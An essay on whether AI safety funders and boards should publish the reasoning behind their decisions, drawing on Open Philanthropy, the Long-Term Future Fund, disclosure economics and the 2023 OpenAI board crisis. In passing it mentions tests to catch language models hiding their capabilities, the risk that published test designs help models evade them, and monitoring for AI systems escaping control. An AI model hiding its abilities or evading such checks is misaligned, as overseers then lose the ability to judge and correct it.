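# Publishing the reasoning behind governance decisions in AI safety: effects on trust, participation and capture

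## What it means to publish the reasoning behind a decision

AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through ordinary failures or because people lose control of very capable systems. A fairly small number of organisations decide which safety research gets money, when a company releases a new model, and what the codes for developers require. Some publish pages of argument explaining these decisions, some publish a single line in a database, and some publish nothing.

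Take an ordinary case. A charitable fund has a committee of five. A small research team asks it for $300,000 over two years to build tests that catch a language model hiding what it can do. The committee reads the proposal, asks two outside researchers for their opinions, argues for an hour and votes three to two to pay for one year only. Afterwards the fund could publish any of these:

- the outcome: the team's name, $150,000, one year, the date
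- the reasons: the majority liked the test design, doubted that the team could hire fast enough to use a second year's money, and put the chance of a useful result at about 40%
- the minutes, including the moment when one member changed her mind over a reviewer's objection
- the votes: three for, two against
- the names: who voted which way, and who wrote which review

Outcome transparency means publishing what a body decided, and rationale transparency means publishing the reasons it gives. Process transparency means publishing records of how it reached the decision, such as minutes, drafts, submissions and vote counts. Each kind can be done with or without attribution, which means linking a view, vote or evaluation to a named person. For example, minutes can include or omit names, and a rationale can come from one signatory or from "the committee".

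Work on how governments use AI makes much the same division. *Artificial intelligence, transparency, and public decision-making* (de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht, 2020) adapts it from Mansbridge's *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation* and treats the forms of transparency as degrees of one thing. Because it is hard to give reasons without revealing the decision, and hard to lay out the process without exposing the reasons, process transparency usually reveals the most and outcome transparency the least. This ordering holds for full minutes but not for a bare vote tally, since an outsider who reads "three to two" learns something about the process but nothing about the reasons. A fund can decide separately whether to publish each of these items, so it helps to keep them distinct.

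The published rationale for a decision may not be the reason anyone voted for it. Three members may vote yes for three different reasons and publish an explanation that all of them can accept.

### Legibility and trust

Legibility is how easily an outsider can follow and check the case for a decision. Publishing more pages does not guarantee it. Forty pages of committee minutes, full of first names and references to earlier grants, could easily be less legible than one good page. De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht describe a sketch from the television comedy *Little Britain* in which an official types in a claimant's details, waits, and announces "Computer says no". They then imagine her turning the screen round to show the claimant an inscrutable algorithm. The claimant would have seen the whole process without understanding it any better. *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill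 and Bardrick, 2017) makes the general point that transparency only puts content in the public domain, and people with little time or knowledge often cannot understand or assess it.

Trust is others' willingness to rely on a body, and trustworthiness is whether the body deserves that reliance, which for O'Neill depends mainly on honesty, competence and reliability. People who call for "more trust" in institutions tend to confuse the two. Her counterexample is Bernie Madoff, who kept the trust of hundreds of investors for almost two decades while he defrauded them. Gresham College's lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* applies this to outside checks, arguing that an audit is not worth having if it leads people to trust the untrustworthy. So if the five-person committee publishes its reasons and applicants come to trust it more, that alone is no evidence that it chooses well, since the reasons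 may just be well written.

### Who decides, and who can ask why

Philanthropic funders pay for a large share of independent safety work. Coefficient Giving (until recently Open Philanthropy) is among the largest. Some funds publish payout reports, which describe a round of grants and often include the fund managers' reasons. Others use the S-Process, in which several evaluators rank projects by marginal value (the good that the next dollar would do) and funders choose whose rankings to follow, rather than relying on a single committee decision. Donors can ask a fund how it used their money, and applicants can ask why it turned them down. The Hewlett Foundation, a large American funder, says it should also share its strategies with the whole field and the public, because its work is meant to serve public welfare.

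Company boards and trusts oversee the firms that build AI. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses some of that company's directors, and OpenAI's board removed the chief executive in November 2023 while telling the public very little about why. Employees have a claim to the reasoning behind a board's decisions because they must carry them out. AI developers decide what to train, release and hold back. The public has a claim to their reasoning because it bears part of the risk without having had a say.

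Outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR and the British government's AI Security Institute, test models and report what they find. Their readers need to know how strong a conclusion a result supports. Other groups draft codes and standards, such as the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. People who sent in comments and firms that have to comply will want to know what the drafters did with those comments.

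A person can be entitled to an explanation without being entitled to have it published. The committee could send the rejected applicant a frank private letter, which might help them more than a cautious public paragraph. In its *Information Sharing* policy, the MacArthur Foundation says it wants to be open but also to protect its relationships with applicants, grantees and employees, and to keep "zones of confidentiality" for planning and deliberation.

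### Three kinds of capture

Capture happens when a body's decisions come to serve an interested party instead of the body's stated purpose. The term comes from the study of government regulation, where writers usually mean capture by industry. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, describe firms co-opting a regulatory regime so that it puts private welfare ahead of public welfare. Capture does not require bribery. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives the standard explanation that industry groups have more resources than the diffuse public and care more about the result. In AI, fast innovation, a wide gap between what firms and regulators know, and the presence of a few very rich companies add to the risk. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, go further and treat these companies' influence as a threat to the rule of law.

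Most bodies in AI safety are not regulators, though, and funders as well as industry can capture them. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) proposes a body to monitor public sources for signs of AI systems escaping control. To keep it independent of AI companies, the paper recommends philanthropy as its main source of money, at around $50 million over the first two to three years. But it acknowledges that philanthropists answer to no electorate, that most AI safety funding is in the United States, and that funders hold particular views about the nature and timing of AI risk, which could shape what the new body monitors and how it presents its findings.

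The remaining kind is capture by an inner circle, which can happen without any outside money. Suppose that two of the five committee members used to work with the applicant and a third shares a house with one of the reviewers. All three may be sincere, but they will still find it easier to believe in people they know than in an equally good team from elsewhere. A lack of independent checks on the research may make this worse. In a small pilot study reported in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) coded ten papers on alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue acceptable goals) and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Only one person did the coding, and with ten papers the true share that cite such a check could be as high as about 28%. Still, a committee that cannot look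 up an independent check has to take someone's word, and it will probably take the word of people it knows.

### Where the norm came from

The practice of publishing reasons came to AI safety from charity evaluation. GiveWell is a non-profit that researches charities and tells donors where their money would do most good. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky defended the practice in *Transparency, measurement, humility* (2007), a blog post from GiveWell's first year. He argued that however hard the staff worked, "we can always be wrong", so they should invite as many people as possible into the conversation. He accused large foundations that kept their reasoning confidential of arrogance, using Bill Gates as his example.

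Readers answered within hours and raised much of what was later debated. One pointed out that Gates already had many advisory boards. Another predicted that openness would attract a lot of scams and bad advice, and doubted that sorting through it would be worth the effort. A charity waiting for a GiveWell decision complained that the decision was late, asked for a specific explanation rather than generalities, and wondered what might happen if all the submitted data were posted online. Karnofsky admitted that he had overstated the point about Gates. He also changed his position slightly, saying that he had put too much weight on the feedback foundations were missing, and that secrecy deprives ordinary donors of what foundations have learned.

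GiveWell took time to put the principle into practice and, by its own account, was still not publishing the full rationale for every funding decision in 2016. Under its current policy, set out in *Our Approach to Transparency* as of January 2024, staff expect to publish a page on every grant they recommend and short notes on programmes they drop, and they keep superseded reviews online. Grantees may review the reasoning and respond to it. GiveWell also publishes agendas and minutes of its board meetings, with redactions to protect job candidates, staff, donors and others. It may withhold a document altogether when preparing it would take too much staff time for too little benefit. It says it will mark such gaps so that readers know something is missing.

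Open Philanthropy began inside GiveWell and meant the "Open" in its name literally. It hoped funders would document and share their research, reasoning, results and mistakes, and in its early years it wrote up most of its grants in depth. Even then, staff sometimes wrote very little about a grant, to save time or because the grantee was uncomfortable, and they wanted to be able to do so without the brevity looking strange. In September 2016 Open Philanthropy stopped producing detailed write-ups by default, as Karnofsky (2016) announced in *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*.

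### Writing clearly and publishing

A year later Open Philanthropy published "Reasoning Transparency", a guide by one of its researchers, Luke Muehlhauser. It became a reference point in effective altruism, the movement around GiveWell and Open Philanthropy that tries to work out how to do the most good. Muehlhauser (2017) starts from the premise that readers of any analysis want to know how much it should change their minds. He mainly recommends opening with a summary that links to the detail, indicating which considerations matter most, and saying how confident you are in each major claim and what support you have for it.

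A writer can offer weak support for a claim, so long as they say it is weak. Muehlhauser's list of kinds of support ranges from careful study of the research to shallow skimming, "a vague impression" and a source the writer no longer remembers. He approves of phrases like "Supposedly (I haven't checked)", which a scientific journal would be unlikely to print. In one of his own reports, he guessed at the cost of some medical trials and told readers that the numbers came from vague memories of conversations and could be off by an order of magnitude. A writer who cannot share most of their reasoning can still be transparent by admitting that.

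None of this creates a duty to publish. The committee could follow every recommendation in a memo that only its five members ever read, stating its 40% and explaining that the figure rests on one reviewer's experience. It could also publish a long, confident rationale that contains no probabilities and doesn't show which claims anyone had checked. The private memo would be better reasoned than the published rationale. Muehlhauser calls GiveWell's review of the Against Malaria Foundation, with its 125 endnotes and archived sources, an "extreme" model that is probably not worth the effort for most analysts, and he says that Open Philanthropy should not try to match it. People who cite him in favour of publishing every decision are going beyond what he argued.

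### The case for and the case against

Publishing the reasoning behind a decision lets outsiders catch errors. Someone outside the committee may have tried the same test design and watched it fail, but they can only usefully say so if they can read the reasoning. According to Karnofsky (2014), in *Challenges of Transparency*, writing for outsiders also improves the thinking before publication, partly because grantees correct the drafts. Published reasons also give people a basis for holding a body accountable, whether they want to punish it or only to hear it explain itself. Mansbridge argues that accountability through explanation can work without monitoring and sanctions. Others can also learn from the reasoning; a new donor who wants to fund AI safety, for example, could start from what the committee worked out and use the months saved for something else.

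Publishing the reasoning also has drawbacks, one of which is that the hours spent writing it up could have gone into the next decision. Publicity may also change the decision through a conformity effect, in which members move towards the expected or popular view because people are watching. A commenter on the 2007 post suspected that boards avoid cameras because nobody wants to look stupid on them. Even before a decision is made, what a body will publish affects who applies, serves, funds or contributes. This is a participation effect, and it may keep a good team from applying if a refusal would become public. Finally, a full account of how the applicant's tests catch a model hiding its abilities would be just as useful to anyone who wanted to get a model past them.

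## What writing up decisions costs, and why funders cut back

Most funders have already put their reasons in writing for themselves, which makes it easy to misjudge how much work a public write-up takes. At Coefficient Giving, the staff member investigating a grant often starts with a short note to senior colleagues. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, the investigation then usually takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the potential grantee's time. If the investigator still likes the project, they write a fuller memo making the case for it, and senior staff typically decide within a week or two. A legal and administrative stage follows, but more than 99.5% of the grants that senior staff approve are funded, so the memo is about as close to the real rationale as any document gets.

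Posting that memo would take a minute, but its author wrote it for colleagues. Take the research team that asked for $300,000 over two years and got $150,000 for one. Suppose the memo records a phone call with the team leader's former supervisor, who said in confidence that he designs superb experiments, that two people quit his last project, and that he will struggle to hire. Deleting her name doesn't protect her, because he has had only two supervisors, so the fund's writer replaces the call with "we had some doubts about hiring". The fund then sends the draft to the team to check for mistakes. The team is about to advertise the jobs and reasonably asks whether the fund could cut that sentence. The public reads only that the committee admired the test design, which is true but leaves out why the team got half of what it asked for.

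Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, used a similar procedure. *Our process for publishing grant pages* explains that the communications team drafts a description of the grant and the reasons for it. The investigator, who knows those reasons best, then approves the text, sometimes after a round of edits. The investigator may also send it to the grantee, who sometimes suggests corrections. Publication can then wait for the grantee's press release or for staff to clear a backlog.

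The work continues after publication, since readers may write in with objections and expect answers. This is the hardest cost to budget for, because the funder doesn't control how many people write or how angry they are.

### Karnofsky's argument for publishing less

In his September 2016 post, Karnofsky said his own organisation had confused the idea that funders should share what they learn with the idea that they should explain themselves fully enough for outsiders to understand and criticise the reasoning behind every decision. He thought GiveWell needed to explain itself that fully, because it asks the public to follow its recommendations and offers its transparency as a reason to do so. Open Philanthropy's job was to give money away as well as it could and share its findings so that others could build on them. He argued that it could publish a great deal for that purpose without trying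 to cover everything.

His main reason was "a rapidly growing gap" between the reasons staff had for their beliefs and the reasons they could share without enormous effort. GiveWell looks for charities whose case anyone can check from public information. Open Philanthropy had given up that condition to back riskier projects with larger possible benefits. It had also hired specialists and built relationships with outside experts, including technical advisers on AI, and it gave their views a lot of weight. A programme officer who trusts a research direction because of many conversations with people in the field has no document to link to.

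His example was two blog posts he had written earlier that year to explain why Open Philanthropy saw the risks from advanced AI as an outstanding philanthropic opportunity. Writing and revising them took more than 70 hours of his time, plus time from many other people, and he thought they gave only a broad outline of the case.

That figure is the best known in this debate, and it is easy to misuse. It covers what the head of the organisation spent on defending a whole area of work to a general audience, so it is a poor guide to the effort needed for a page on one grant. If anything, the two posts should have made later pages on AI grants easier to write, because staff could link to the general case and write only about the team and the project.

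Karnofsky also thought that the gap had made publication less useful. General readers couldn't see the full case, so few of them sent helpful criticism, and staff got most of it from the communities that knew the subject best. This is plausible but slightly circular, because people who see only an outline can't comment on the rest, and their silence doesn't show what they would have said about it. The general public also includes specialists whom no programme officer has met, and the funder can't tell them from other readers until they respond to something they have read.

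Publishing also carried risks because Open Philanthropy worked on contested subjects. Opponents could read about a grantee's plans and prepare for them, particularly in policy work, and some might harass staff. Readers could also misunderstand the funder in ways that made it less attractive as an employer or partner and made experts less willing to give it feedback. On AI, he expected some people to see Open Philanthropy as alarmist and hostile to technology, and others as overconfident and obsessed with technology. He thought staff had mostly managed these risks so far, but only by taking a lot of time and care over what they published.

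The risk that opponents will use published information is a good reason for funders to say little about a campaign for a new law, but a much weaker reason to say little about a grant for studying the inner workings of language models, where there may be no such opponents.

The last change was in who wrote the public explanations. Programme officers had once written a single document that both recommended the grant to colleagues and explained it to the public. By 2016 they wrote only for colleagues, and other staff produced the public version. Karnofsky said this made the organisation more efficient overall, because officers could concentrate on grants. But public write-ups now needed an extra layer of staff, and they no longer helped the organisation keep track of its own thinking. Part of the work of publishing therefore came from the organisation's choice of who did the writing. The old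 arrangement probably had a drawback too, since an officer who knows that the grantee will read the memo may leave out unflattering details, such as staff resignations.

Karnofsky didn't propose secrecy. Open Philanthropy would stop writing in detail about every grant, but he expected it to go on doing so for many of them, especially those that were representative of its thinking or interesting to others. He also kept:

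- a database giving the date, amount and recipient of nearly every grant
- pages on the reasoning and strategy behind each focus area
- blog posts about major changes of mind, and annual reviews
- notes from some conversations with experts, where the expert was comfortable with it
- fuller disclosure to particular people whom staff trusted to keep a confidence

Occasionally even a database entry would have to wait, for example if it revealed tactics in a political dispute. He also used the word "transparency" less and preferred "openness" and "information sharing", because he thought "transparency" suggested completeness.

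In effect, he kept outcome transparency for almost all grants and moved most of the rationale from individual grants to focus areas. He wanted readers to understand the "big picture" and decide whether the organisation's way of reasoning appealed to them. He wrote that the practical changes were "relatively minor" for the time being.

### What happened to the large grants

In 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $10.7 million over 18 months for Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI alignment, but its three-sentence page on the grant gives no reason for it. The page states the amount and the recipient, describes Redwood in a dozen or so words, mentions earlier support and names the focus area.

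The 2021 and 2023 grant pages are much like the 2022 one. In 2021 Open Philanthropy announced four grants to Redwood totalling $9.42 million, with a note that the investigator had reviewed the page but not written it, and that Redwood's staff had reviewed it too. In 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended another $5.3 million, about half the 2022 figure, though the grants may have covered different lengths of time. A reader can't tell whether the funder had become less enthusiastic, Redwood needed less, or another donor had stepped in. The three pages cover about $25.4 million in grants, but someone new to the field could read them all without learning what anyone at Open Philanthropy thought of Redwood's research. Before 2016, by contrast, Open Philanthropy had said it generally found it valuable to set out its "hopes for and reservations about a given grant".

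Redwood was not unusual. Grilo (2024), in *Should the main text of the write-ups of Open Philanthropy’s large grants*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, looked at the largest grant in each of the funder's 30 focus areas. The grants averaged $14.2 million, and their write-ups averaged two and a half paragraphs, not counting standard lines such as the investigator's name. Of the 30 write-ups, 23 were a single paragraph. The sample leaves out smaller grants, but if Open Philanthropy explained any of its decisions at length, one would expect it to explain these.

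The most popular reply, by MathiasKB, got more votes than the post. He had seen some of the internal analyses, thought they were pretty good and wished they were public. But he offered to bet that if Open Philanthropy published them, somebody would examine one and find factual errors that any specialist could have caught. Somebody else would call the work irresponsible and ask why the funder hadn't responded yet. Then a new post would cite the episode as proof that the movement's leaders were incompetent. The errors would be real, he said, but removing them wouldn't be worth the effort. He wanted readers to be "high in criticism, but low in judgement" before funders became more open.

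Others thought he had the consequences wrong. One said that GiveWell's published spreadsheets attract plenty of nitpicking but still made him take its judgment more seriously. Another added that GiveWell had revised its estimates many times after public feedback and had dropped whole programmes. He contrasted this with Open Philanthropy's funding of Wytham Abbey, a country house near Oxford bought as a conference venue, which people were arguing about before the funder had published even a paragraph on it. Saying little did not spare Open Philanthropy from having to answer critics in that case.

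GiveWell is an awkward comparison, though, because it exists to advise the public and has staff and procedures for doing that. A commenter named Jason seems to have made the better reply, which was that a funder could publish more than one paragraph without publishing a complete internal memo. An error in a five-paragraph summary would also be more likely to matter than an error on page 23 of an analysis, because a sensible writer puts the important considerations in the summary. MathiasKB's argument depends on the errors being mostly trivial. If even a few of them would have changed the decision or the amount, the benefits of publishing could easily outweigh the work involved. Neither side had any data on how often that happens.

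When a funder doesn't explain its decisions, some of the resulting work also falls on people outside it, and the funder will miss that work if it counts only its own staff hours. Applicants who don't know the criteria write hopeless proposals, which the funder's staff then have to read. Other donors repeat the funder's investigations. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, an announcement of a public database for AI safety funding, describes grantees explaining the same things to every potential funder in parallel email threads.

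### What Coefficient Giving publishes in 2026

Since the renaming, the organisation has published less about each grant. Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants* describes a database for each fund that covers the vast majority of its grants. Entries usually appear within a few months, although staff sometimes wait for the grantee to make an announcement, and some entries group similar grants together. From 2012 through mid-2025, Coefficient Giving also published a page for most grants with a brief summary of the grantee's work. Those pages are still online, but it no longer routinely makes new ones. In 2023 it mostly stopped naming individual recipients on grant pages, and it has removed some names from older pages.

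It keeps a few grants entirely unpublished, where publication could endanger the grantee, invade someone's privacy or make the work much less effective. It does not promise to give reasons for the rest, and it sets no threshold above which a grant gets a longer explanation.

Funding for AI safety has meanwhile grown. Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI*, the web page of its main AI fund, reports a total of more than 570 grants. Coefficient's technical safety team alone made over $150 million in grants in 2025, according to *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a notice from the research training programme MATS offering junior places on the team. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* mentions a $160 million grant, Coefficient's largest ever in AI safety.

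Coefficient still publishes Karnofsky's big picture, explaining on its AI fund's page why it thinks AI systems may soon outperform people at nearly all cognitive work and why that could go badly. Staff still write up their reasons internally, and MATS lists grant write-ups among the junior grantmakers' duties. But Coefficient has mostly stopped publishing explanations of individual grants, where readers could learn why a particular team got the money and what worried the person who recommended the grant.

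### The Long-Term Future Fund tries the opposite

The Long-Term Future Fund is part of EA Funds, which pools money from many donors and lets small committees give it away. In April 2019 it published explanations for 23 recommended grants totaling $923,150. The committee member most excited about each grant wrote the explanation if they had time, so the length ranged from a couple of sentences to several pages.

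Oliver Habryka wrote and signed many of the long write-ups. He said that some grants had arguments that would be easier to defend in public, but that he had tried to describe the thinking that had actually moved him. He wrote that a grant to someone studying AI safety before a doctorate was "probably the one I feel least confident about", and explained that he hadn't had time to look closely at the reviews he had received. He doubted that one doctoral student's line of research would lead to much, but recommended funding the student because he admired how the student worked and because researchers he trusted were more optimistic.

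Even these explanations left out confidential material. Committee members repeatedly cited praise from "multiple people" they trusted, but readers could not judge how much weight to give that praise without knowing who gave it.

More than 180 comments followed. Some readers admired the candour, and one said it had made him think much better of the fund. Others criticised particular grants. One grant paid for copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long piece of fan fiction that teaches scientific thinking, as prizes for about 650 young competitors at mathematics olympiads. Another supported a former workshop instructor who was recovering from burnout. Commenters also complained about money going to grantmakers' friends. One commenter counted four grants, worth $138,000, about which several people had raised concerns that remained unresolved.

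The discussion also revealed how the fund chose grantees, which readers could not have learned from a table of names and amounts. Asked why the fund had turned down promising applications, Habryka said that sometimes the plan seemed good but he didn't have the time to assess the applicant. He said this probably explained why the list leaned towards people the committee already knew. When someone objected, he replied that he had never dealt directly with about six of the 14 grantees he had written up, although recommendations from people he trusted did count for a lot.

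One participant worried that some of the critical comments would make people less likely to become grantmakers, even less likely to publish their reasons, and least likely of all to answer questions about them. He compared the critics to a parent who spends a grown child's long-awaited phone call complaining that the child never calls. Someone else replied that people with this much influence over a movement needed to hear every criticism and should cherish it. Both could be right, since criticism can improve a current decision and also make funders less willing to explain the next one.

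The clearest correction of a factual error in the thread came from an applicant who had read the feedback privately. Habryka had posted his feedback on the EA Hotel, which offered nearly free lodging in Blackpool to people working on effective altruism projects and which the fund had not supported that round. One of his objections was that the hotel had been too keen on press coverage. The man behind it replied that he had never courted the press and that reporters had turned up uninvited. Habryka added a note saying that he now thought his point was "mostly false". The two had already had this exchange by email before either of them posted it. The correction supports Karnofsky's view that the useful criticism comes from people who know the subject, and it suggests that a funder could catch many of its errors just by showing applicants its reasons.

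### From payout reports to a database

EA Funds did not keep detailed reports as its normal practice. At one of its funds, the EA Infrastructure Fund, Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues reported on 42 grants worth $1.7 million from May to August 2021. They told readers that they were giving less detail than in the previous round because writing the report took time away from grants. They also thought that donors and applicants would learn less from another detailed report after already having one and a public question-and-answer session. They thought extra time was best spent actively encouraging better applications.

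Michael Aird, one of the managers, said he had made numerical forecasts that informed his decisions on most of his grants. He didn't publish them because many would be hard to interpret without much more context, some were sensitive, and the fund was keeping its reports fairly brief. By the standards of Muehlhauser's guide, these forecasts would have been the most valuable parts to include, since they showed how confident the decision-maker was. The report still had a few paragraphs on some grants. One $10,000 grant went to an anonymous applicant, as EA Funds allows.

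EA Funds later launched a public database listing the fund, the recipient, a short description of the project and the amount. The announcement called the old payout reports "excellent" but said they came out too slowly and took up time that managers could better spend evaluating applications. A database could stay more or less up to date. Delay is a drawback of rationale transparency that the debate tends to overlook. An explanation that arrives a year late is little use to someone deciding whether to apply this month.

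Some reports still appeared. By the time of Grilo's post, the Long-Term Future Fund was making about 200 grants a year. Its latest report covered 327 grants in 13,000 words, but only 15 of them got more than a sentence. Across EA Funds, the median database description was 15 words. Linch, who worked there, replied that the organisation had two full-time employees and some contractors, and that he was more or less the only one with both the time and the inclination to write for the public. He said the Long-Term Future Fund had published detailed reasoning when it made 27 grants in a cycle, but that doing so now would require him to write 500 to 1,000 pages a year. He asked his critics which of his other posts he should drop to do it.

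This argument differs from Karnofsky's and is better for a small fund. The cost of explanations rises with the number of grants, while the benefit of catching a mistake rises with the money at stake. Suppose a decent explanation, including replies to critics, takes 20 hours at $150 an hour, or $3,000. Suppose also that one explanation in a hundred leads the funder to move a tenth of the grant to something twice as good. The expected gain is then about $10,700 for the $10.7 million Redwood grant and $43 for a $43,000 grant, which is roughly the Long-Term Future Fund's average on Grilo's figures.

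These numbers are invented, and changing them could change the conclusion. Anyone who thinks good grantmakers are very scarce might value their time at ten times their pay, in which case even the Redwood write-up would not be worth writing. The calculation also leaves out everything that other donors and applicants would learn. But it suggests that a lack of time is a much better excuse for a 15-word description of a small grant than for three sentences on $10.7 million, particularly since one commenter put Open Philanthropy's staff at around 120.

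### Cheaper ways to explain

A fund can explain just a sample of its grants. Jason suggested writing properly about a random 10%, chosen after the fund has made its decisions. Grilo guessed that this would give more than half the value of explaining them all, and noted that the Long-Term Future Fund had already picked some grants for longer explanations at random, after sorting them into tiers. Grilo wanted larger grants to have a higher chance of selection. Jason agreed only in part, because managers who know which grants are likely to be selected might take special care over those.

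Writing up a random sample of grants can be informative. If a fund makes 200 grants and ten are bad enough that any informed reader would notice, a random sample of 20 has about a two in three chance of including at least one of the ten. At 20 hours per write-up, the sample takes 400 hours, compared with 4,000 for all the grants. However, it doesn't help someone who wants to know about a particular grant that wasn't drawn.

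Funders can also have applicants publish their own applications, as Manifund, a small platform for funding projects, does. Austin, who works there, estimated that an application contains about 70% of the context a grantmaker has, and that more than 80% of applications in effective altruism would be suitable for posting. This takes the funder almost no work. But an application is the applicant's case for the money, and the missing 30% presumably includes the funder's doubts and the referees' comments. Published applications can also be used against grantees. Open Philanthropy used to post grantees' proposals, including one from the *Guardian* for journalism on factory farming, which the meat industry used as evidence that the newspaper was biased and only wanted the money.

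AI writing tools seem an obvious way to reduce the hours people say they spend writing up decisions. A language model can turn a ten-page memo into a clear public page in under a minute, flag names that should be removed, and adapt the explanation for donors and for applicants. For a fund with 200 grants and two employees, that could remove much of the drafting. It should also weaken the case for publishing only 15 words about a grant when a decent internal memo already exists.

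A model helps less with the other difficulties of publishing. Somebody still has to ask the former supervisor what she is willing to see in print, and wait for the team to check the draft. Opponents can use an accurate page just as easily no matter who drafted it, and they can also use models to search hundreds of pages for something damaging. A model can draft replies to critics, but if a critic is right, someone with authority has to decide whether to change the grant. A model also can't recover a reason that never got into the memo, and much of Karnofsky's gap consisted of judgment that staff had picked up in conversation.

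Rationales drafted by language models also have to be checked. Linch argued in 2024 that it is easy to write thousands of uninformative words, "especially in the age of LLMs", and that a better test of openness is how much people know about a fund's work. A model asked to turn a thin memo into a full rationale may well supply plausible reasons that nobody on the committee held. Only people who were at the discussion can catch this, so a manager has to compare the draft closely with what she remembers of the argument. This takes up the manager's time, which EA Funds was trying to save when it moved to a database.

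## How explanations and silence change trust

A fund that publishes 15 words about a grant saves its managers time, but applicants and donors then have to guess whether the managers were busy or had reasons they didn't want to show anyone. A well-known argument in economics implies that outsiders should suspect the managers of hiding their reasons.

### Why silence looks like bad news

Sanford Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, worked out the argument for sellers who know more than buyers about their goods. The argument applies equally well to a body that knows how good its reasons are. Suppose the strength of those reasons is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100. The public knows the range but can't see the number. The body wants the public to think as well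 of its reasons as possible, and it can publish them or keep quiet. It can't fake them without being caught. Assume for now that publishing costs nothing.

Suppose the strength of governance bodies' reasons is spread evenly from 0 to 100. If none of them published, the public would assume that each body's reasons had the average strength, 50. Every body above 50 would therefore publish to avoid being underestimated. The public could then infer that the silent bodies were between 0 and 50, and would lower its estimate of them to 25. Bodies between 25 and 50 would then gain by publishing too, which would lower the average again. This would continue until only a body at 0 had nothing to gain by publishing.

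Boyan Jovanovic (1982) and Robert Verrecchia (1983) added a downside to disclosure. Suppose publishing takes staff time and annoys grantees, and a body would give up 10 points of its public rating to avoid this. Let *t* be the strength at which a body is indifferent between publishing and staying silent. Every body below *t* stays silent, so the public rates a silent body at *t*/2. A body exactly at *t* gets *t* − 10 if it publishes and *t*/2 if it doesn't. These are equal when *t* is 20, so one body in five stays silent, and the public rightly gives silent bodies a low rating of 10 out of 100.

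If the cost rises to 40, the same calculation gives *t* − 40 = *t*/2, so *t* is 80. Four bodies in five now stay silent, including many with good reasons for their decisions, and the public rates them at 40, only a little below the 50 it would give a body it knew nothing about. At a cost of 50 or more, nobody publishes, and the public learns nothing from silence.

What outsiders should conclude from a missing explanation therefore depends on how much work they think it would have taken to write. This gives a funder good reason to say how long its write-ups take, as Karnofsky did with his 70 hours. It also helps explain why Open Philanthropy wanted to write briefly about some grants without the brevity looking strange. A short page stands out when most are long, but once nearly all are short, readers can't use length to pick out the weak grants. A policy of writing short pages protects the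 funder as a whole less than it protects individual grants, because the funder chose the policy and people can wonder why.

Some bodies can't explain their decisions because they promised someone confidentiality. Ronald Dye (1985) analysed a similar problem, in which investors can't tell whether a company's managers have anything to disclose. Suppose the strength of a body's reasons is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, and half of all bodies are unable to publish. Those that can publish will then stay silent only if their reasons score below about 41, which is also the public's best estimate for a silent body. If only one body in ten is unable to publish, the figure drops to 24. So a body bound by confidentiality is judged less harshly when outsiders believe such promises are common, but so is a body that stays silent because its reasons are weak. Donors face this problem whenever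 a fund won't name a grantee.

In practice, people are often less suspicious of silence than they should be. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin (2021) gave some participants secret numbers and let them either report the number or say nothing to a partner, who then had to guess it. Participants with low numbers tended to say nothing, and their partners guessed too high. Similarly, Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo found that films that studios had kept from critics before release earned more than their quality would predict. A fund can probably say little without raising suspicion among readers who aren't paying much attention, but not among readers who are paying close attention, as OpenAI's employees were in November 2023.

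### Five days at OpenAI

A non-profit board controlled OpenAI and could dismiss its chief executive. On November 16, 2023, four of the six directors met by video and voted to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, from the board.

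The next day, a Friday, the board announced that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", that this had made it harder for the board to do its job, and that it no longer had confidence in him. As Axios' *What OpenAI's board was thinking* pointed out, companies usually announce an executive's departure with faint praise or say the executive wants to spend more time with family. An accusation this blunt made people expect details, but the board gave no examples.

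People guessed at the reason. Some supposed that the directors had clashed with Altman over the speed of AI development, and others that OpenAI had made an alarming technical breakthrough. In an internal memo that leaked on Saturday, OpenAI denied that the cause was malfeasance or anything to do with its finances, safety or security, and blamed a breakdown in communications. This ruled out the more dramatic theories but left people without a better explanation.

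In the economists' argument, reasons vary only from weak to strong, but this silence could reflect badly on either Altman or the directors. At first many observers assumed that Altman must have done something dreadful. As the days passed without any sign of it, the silence began to look like evidence that the directors had no case.

The directors had made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Soon she and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain the firing or resign, or the executive team would quit, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the *Wall Street Journal*. McCauley later testified that directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say "There's been an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, asked the board for clarity while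 preparing to hire Altman and his staff. More than 700 employees, nearly the whole company, signed a letter threatening to leave unless Altman returned. Murati and Sutskever both signed, though Sutskever had voted to fire him.

On November 21 the board agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats.

### Why the directors said so little

Much of the evidence had come from Murati, as Hagey described in her 2025 book about Altman, *The Optimist*, and in an excerpt the *Wall Street Journal* ran beforehand. Murati had complained to directors about Altman's management, and many of the screenshots Sutskever compiled for them were hers. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI #12*, takes Hagey's account to mean that the directors stayed quiet largely to protect Murati. They were also counting on her support.

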